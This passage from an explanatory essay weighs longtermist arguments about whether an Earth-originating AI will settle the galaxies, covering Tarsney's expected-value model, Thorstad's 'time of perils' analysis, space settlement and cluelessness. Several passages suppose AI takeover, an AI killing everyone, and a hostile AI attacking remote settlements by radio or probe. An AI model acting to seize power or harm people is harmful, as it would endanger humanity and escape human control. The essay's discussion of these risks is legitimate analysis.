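Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds a more careful version of this view. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so much greater than humans that they would willingly hand over the future to it. He thinks it should at least be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea, where the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing.

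If such a being had richer experiences and better values than people, it would be hard to insist on reserving the galaxies for creatures with human bodies. But that would be a reason to share the galaxies with it, not to let it kill or replace people who are already alive. It would also be no reason to hurry, since people could first spend a century finding out whether the being was conscious and kind.

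### An ideology of the rich?

Other critics ask who is making these plans, and for whose benefit. Scientific American describes the label TESCREAL, which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru invented for overlapping beliefs in the technology industry: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The physicist and writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that billionaires' dreams of space empires and superintelligent servants are about power over people today, not preparation for the future. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker also thinks the plans are implausible. *Tech billionaires and power* (Kirschey and Hauer, 2026) reports similar fears that these ideologies concentrate decisions in an elite and sideline democratic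 oversight.

An argument isn't wrong just because rich people like it, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't depend on who pays for the rockets. The label also groups together people who disagree about the most important question. Page wanted no restraint on digital minds, while Ord would have humanity wait for centuries if necessary.

The critics have a stronger argument about who gets to decide. Some sceptics of space settlement ask which part of humanity it would save. *We the Living* replies that humans are a single species, so there are no separate "humanities" to choose between. That is true, but it leaves open who would get a place on the ship and who would write the AI's goals. Astronomical numbers can make the wishes of eight billion living people look negligible, and anyone who would rather not consult them can use this as an excuse. The objection is strongest against AI succession,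 because a few companies could bring that about without asking anyone. A long reflection or an agreed division would work only with the consent of a great many people.

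## How far can forecasts about the very long run be trusted?

The forecast that an AI from Earth will control and preserve the universe comes true only if six conditions all hold:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It can send working machines to other galaxies.
3. It wants to expand, or competition favours AIs that do.
4. Its control lasts.
5. Nobody else has already taken the territory.
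6. It preserves what it controls instead of using it up.

For example, if each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, it is 0.5⁶, or just under 2%. Someone can therefore think every step is likely and still expect the whole forecast to fail. To be 90% sure of all six, they must be about 98% sure of each.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People tend to judge the steps separately, and shared causes can then make the product badly wrong. Suppose some unknown fact about technology gives every step either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance when judged alone, but the chance of all six is ½(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶), or about 27%, which is 17 times the result of multiplying six 50% chances. A shared cause can also have the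 opposite effect. If superintelligence and intergalactic travel are easy, other civilisations have probably managed them too, which makes the fifth condition less likely.

Forecasters have tried to predict when the first condition might be met. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. An AI could meet a forecaster's definition of AGI and still fall short of superintelligence. The exact date hardly matters on a cosmic scale, because by Ord's figure a delay from 2045 to 2100 would put only about one in 90 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

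### Physics is easier to forecast than politics

Nobody has a track record of forecasting thousands of years ahead, let alone billions. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, reviews the available evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predict politics less accurately the further ahead they look, and that their accuracy approaches chance about five years out. Studies of "long-range" forecasting typically cover a few decades at most, and many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. Societies may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences today lead to very different outcomes later.

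Some things can be predicted much further ahead. Tarsney remarks that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be reasonably confident that it would still be there in a million years. The second condition is partly predictable in this way, since the speed of light and the expansion of space limit what any machine can reach. An AI's goals are much harder to predict, as politics is.

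An AI that fixed its goals permanently would make the future easier to predict. A forecast over a billion years would then depend only on physics and on which goals the AI ended up with. People might settle those goals within the next century or so, but political forecasts have never proved reliable over anything close to a century.

### Tarsney's model

Unreliable forecasts might still be worth acting on if enough is at stake. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions could affect the far future. It draws on calculations like Bostrom's, in which the far future could contain an astronomical number of lives. Tarsney asks whether the size of the future makes up for how hard it is to influence predictably.

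He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is research to prevent human extinction, for example from engineered diseases. He counts only the benefits this research would bring more than 1,000 years from now by enabling civilisation to survive until then.

In his main model, the survivors then spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the volume they have settled grows as the cube of time. Meanwhile, random events can erase the difference the money made. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, aliens or a new intelligent species on Earth might have taken its place. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The expected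 value of the research is

EV = p × ∫ [E + S × n(vt)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt, from t = 0 to 10¹⁴ years

Here p is how much the money raises the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, and E and S are the value produced each year on Earth and around each settled star. After t years at speed v, settlers have travelled a distance vt, and n(vt) is the number of stars within that distance. Tarsney mostly chose values unfavourable to longtermism:

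| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of survival (p) | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Value on Earth (E) | 6 billion healthy life-years a year |
| Value per settled star (S) | 300 million healthy life-years a year |
| Speed of settlement (v) | 10% of light speed |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 200 billion |
| End of the period | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |

To get p, he assumed that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work.

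The rate r is the hardest value to estimate, so Tarsney tried many.

| Average time between erasing events | Value of the research, relative to public health | Time by which 99% of that value has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 7,400 years | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 5.6 million years |

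The research is better than public health if erasing events come less than once every 7,400 years on average, which is a risk of about 1.3% per century. Its value depends steeply on the rate of these events, r, because the integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over all future time is 6/r⁴. If r falls to a tenth of its value, settlers have ten times as long on average, so they fill 1,000 times the volume and keep it for ten times as long. That makes the research 10,000 times as valuable, but only while settlers are still filling the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser beyond it.

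Most of the value may therefore come long before anyone could fill the affectable universe. If an erasing event happened once every 100,000 years, 99% of the value would come within about a million years. By then, settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would still not have reached the far edge of the Milky Way. Tarsney suggests that people should perhaps care about thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

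If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the case is much weaker. With the same cautious estimates, the research is better only if erasing events come less often than once every 83 million years. With a more generous estimate of p and a future Solar System that supports 100 times today's value, that limit would rise to about once every 170 years.

### Tiny chances of huge outcomes

Since nobody knows r, Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to use a single best guess. Suppose someone gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will ever settle space and, if they do, a 1-in-1,000 chance that erasing events come no more than once in a million years. The chance of both is one in a million. If both happen, the research would be 47 million times as valuable as public health, so this possibility alone makes the research's expected value 47 times that of public health.

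If we add a one-in-a-million chance that each settled star could support Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ simulated lives, the research becomes more than 100 billion times as valuable as public health. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Even in that scenario, the donation has only 2 chances in 100 trillion of changing the outcome.

Tarsney thinks that longtermism survives his test if people should always maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that this result may rely on letting such tiny probabilities decide what to do, which philosophers call fanaticism. The answer also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. One reviewer suggested that the chance of such vast populations, or of settlement at 80% of light speed, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case those possibilities would add practically nothing to the expected value. Tarsney considers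 this estimate overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

None of this makes the cosmic scenario likely. Someone who accepts the reasoning might find a one-in-a-trillion chance worth acting on, but a chance that small is not a reason to predict that an AI will fill the galaxies.

### Does early influence wash out?

Tarsney's example is only about whether a civilisation exists. Some people accept that extinction could matter for billions of years but think other early influences fade, as the effects of most ancient decisions have. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, or more likely to happen later anyway.

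MacAskill replies that history may be a poor guide because the things that kept societies changing could end. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. AIs with permanent goals, rulers who never die or a lasting division of the stars could similarly stop societies from changing.

It could also happen soon. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, questions that now sound like science fiction would become urgent, which might include launching probes to other galaxies.

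MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, removing a third of the variance would mean that events this century shifted those odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. The figure is MacAskill's judgement and is not calculated from data.

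A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone can improve the future. All the uncertainty disappears when a roulette ball settles, but the gamblers had no control over where it landed. MacAskill recognises this, and says that an early influence must be predictably good or bad as well as lasting. His mechanisms are good evidence that some effects could last, but weaker evidence that people can tell in advance which ones will be good.

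Still, he finds an inconsistency in the wash-out view. If an AI killed everyone, it would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would be bad in the long run has to believe that a human civilisation would be better than the AI's. That person would then find it hard to insist that nobody could ever judge, for example, whether a future led by the United States would be better than one led by China.

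### High risk makes for a short future

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges people who believe both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is astronomically important. He argues that the first belief undermines the second, because a species that faces high risk every century probably won't last long enough to have an astronomical future.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of all later centuries is

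v(1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only four centuries long, and at 0.1% it is 999. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century in either case, because when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more of it but protects a shorter expected future.

The argument is less damaging if the future gets more valuable over time, because growth can make reducing risk astronomically valuable again, though much more easily when risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the cube of time, as settled space does in Tarsney's model, Thorstad's method makes the same one-tenth reduction worth about 60 times the value of the present century at 20% risk per century, and about 75 million times at 0.2%.

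People who accept the 20% figure can reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology makes the present unusually dangerous, but risk will fall sharply if people survive it. Thorstad agrees that this could make the argument work if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one and assuming no growth.

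| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

He doubts that risk will fall so far and so fast. New technologies created today's dangers, and more powerful ones may create worse. He finds the claim that humanity will grow wiser too vague. He also thinks that if all countries acted as one, they would care at most about 20 times as much about preventing extinction, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people.

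In an online discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that risk falls after two centuries to one in 10 billion per century is enough to make the reduction from 20% to 18% worth about 160 centuries. But a very unlikely outcome then supplies almost all the value, which is the same problem as in Tarsney's model.

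Uncertainty about the risk also helps Thorstad's opponents in a less extreme way. Suppose someone thinks the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. If humanity survives another ten centuries, they should be about 90% confident in the lower figure, because survival would have been unlikely at the higher one. So they can expect the survivors to be fairly safe even if the true risk never changes.

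High existential risk is also a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will fill the universe than to doubt that humans will. If the risk were 20% and half of it came from AI takeover, there would be a 10% chance of a catastrophe for people after which the AI might survive and settle the galaxies.

### Would settling space lower the risk?

Thorstad accepts that scattered settlements would protect humanity from natural disasters, but notes that Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole, so most of the danger comes from people and their technology. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars. Settlements light-years apart might be safer, but would come too late to keep the time of perils short.

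Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only a few settlements need to survive. Some groups would move away to avoid the rest of humanity and could refuse all messages from outside, so a hostile AI couldn't take over their computers by radio. A commenter objects that the AI could send a killer probe, which would be easier than founding a colony. Rendall thinks few AIs would bother to attack such remote settlements and that distance would help the defenders. But an AI that wanted all the matter in the Solar System would have a reason to attack, and even present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years.

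The value of settlement depends mainly on how much danger the settlements share. If ten worlds each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing them all in that century would be about one in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). If there were also a 1% chance of something that destroys all ten, such as a hostile AI, the chance of losing them all would be about 1%, and settling more worlds would barely lower it. In Thorstad's table, a 1% risk per century is too high to give the future an astronomical value.

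Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign singleton could end it by suppressing all the other risks at once. The singleton would need the same kind of lasting control that the original forecast assumes.

### Cluelessness

Even if an action will affect the far future, people may have no idea whether it will do more good than harm. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything people do can change who meets whom, and therefore who is born centuries later.

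The unknown effects of many everyday acts may not matter, because they plausibly cancel out in expectation. Helping someone across the road is as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one. Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the harder cases are those with serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, slowing down AI development might allow time to make AI safe, or might give the lead to a less careful developer.

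Giving a single probability for an outcome in the far future may imply more knowledge than anyone has. Suppose a policy would either improve the far future or do an equal amount of damage, and the evidence supports any probability of improvement from 40% to 60%. The policy's expected value is positive at 60% and equally negative at 40%, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to adopt it. Tarsney's calculation avoids this problem by assuming precise probabilities, though he acknowledges that the case for longtermism may be weaker without them.

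*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) responds to this problem by favouring robustly good strategies, such as more international cooperation. This is sensible where a strategy looks good under many different forecasts. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because cooperation could also lead to a world government that nobody can remove.

Cluelessness is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know which decisions today will be best for distant galaxies. But saving a life now also has unknown effects that continue for centuries, so cluelessness is not a special reason to ignore the far future in favour of present-day charity. It also does not cast doubt on the physical limits to what an AI could reach. And if nobody can justify a precise probability that machines from Earth will settle other galaxies, near-certainty that they never will is also unjustified.
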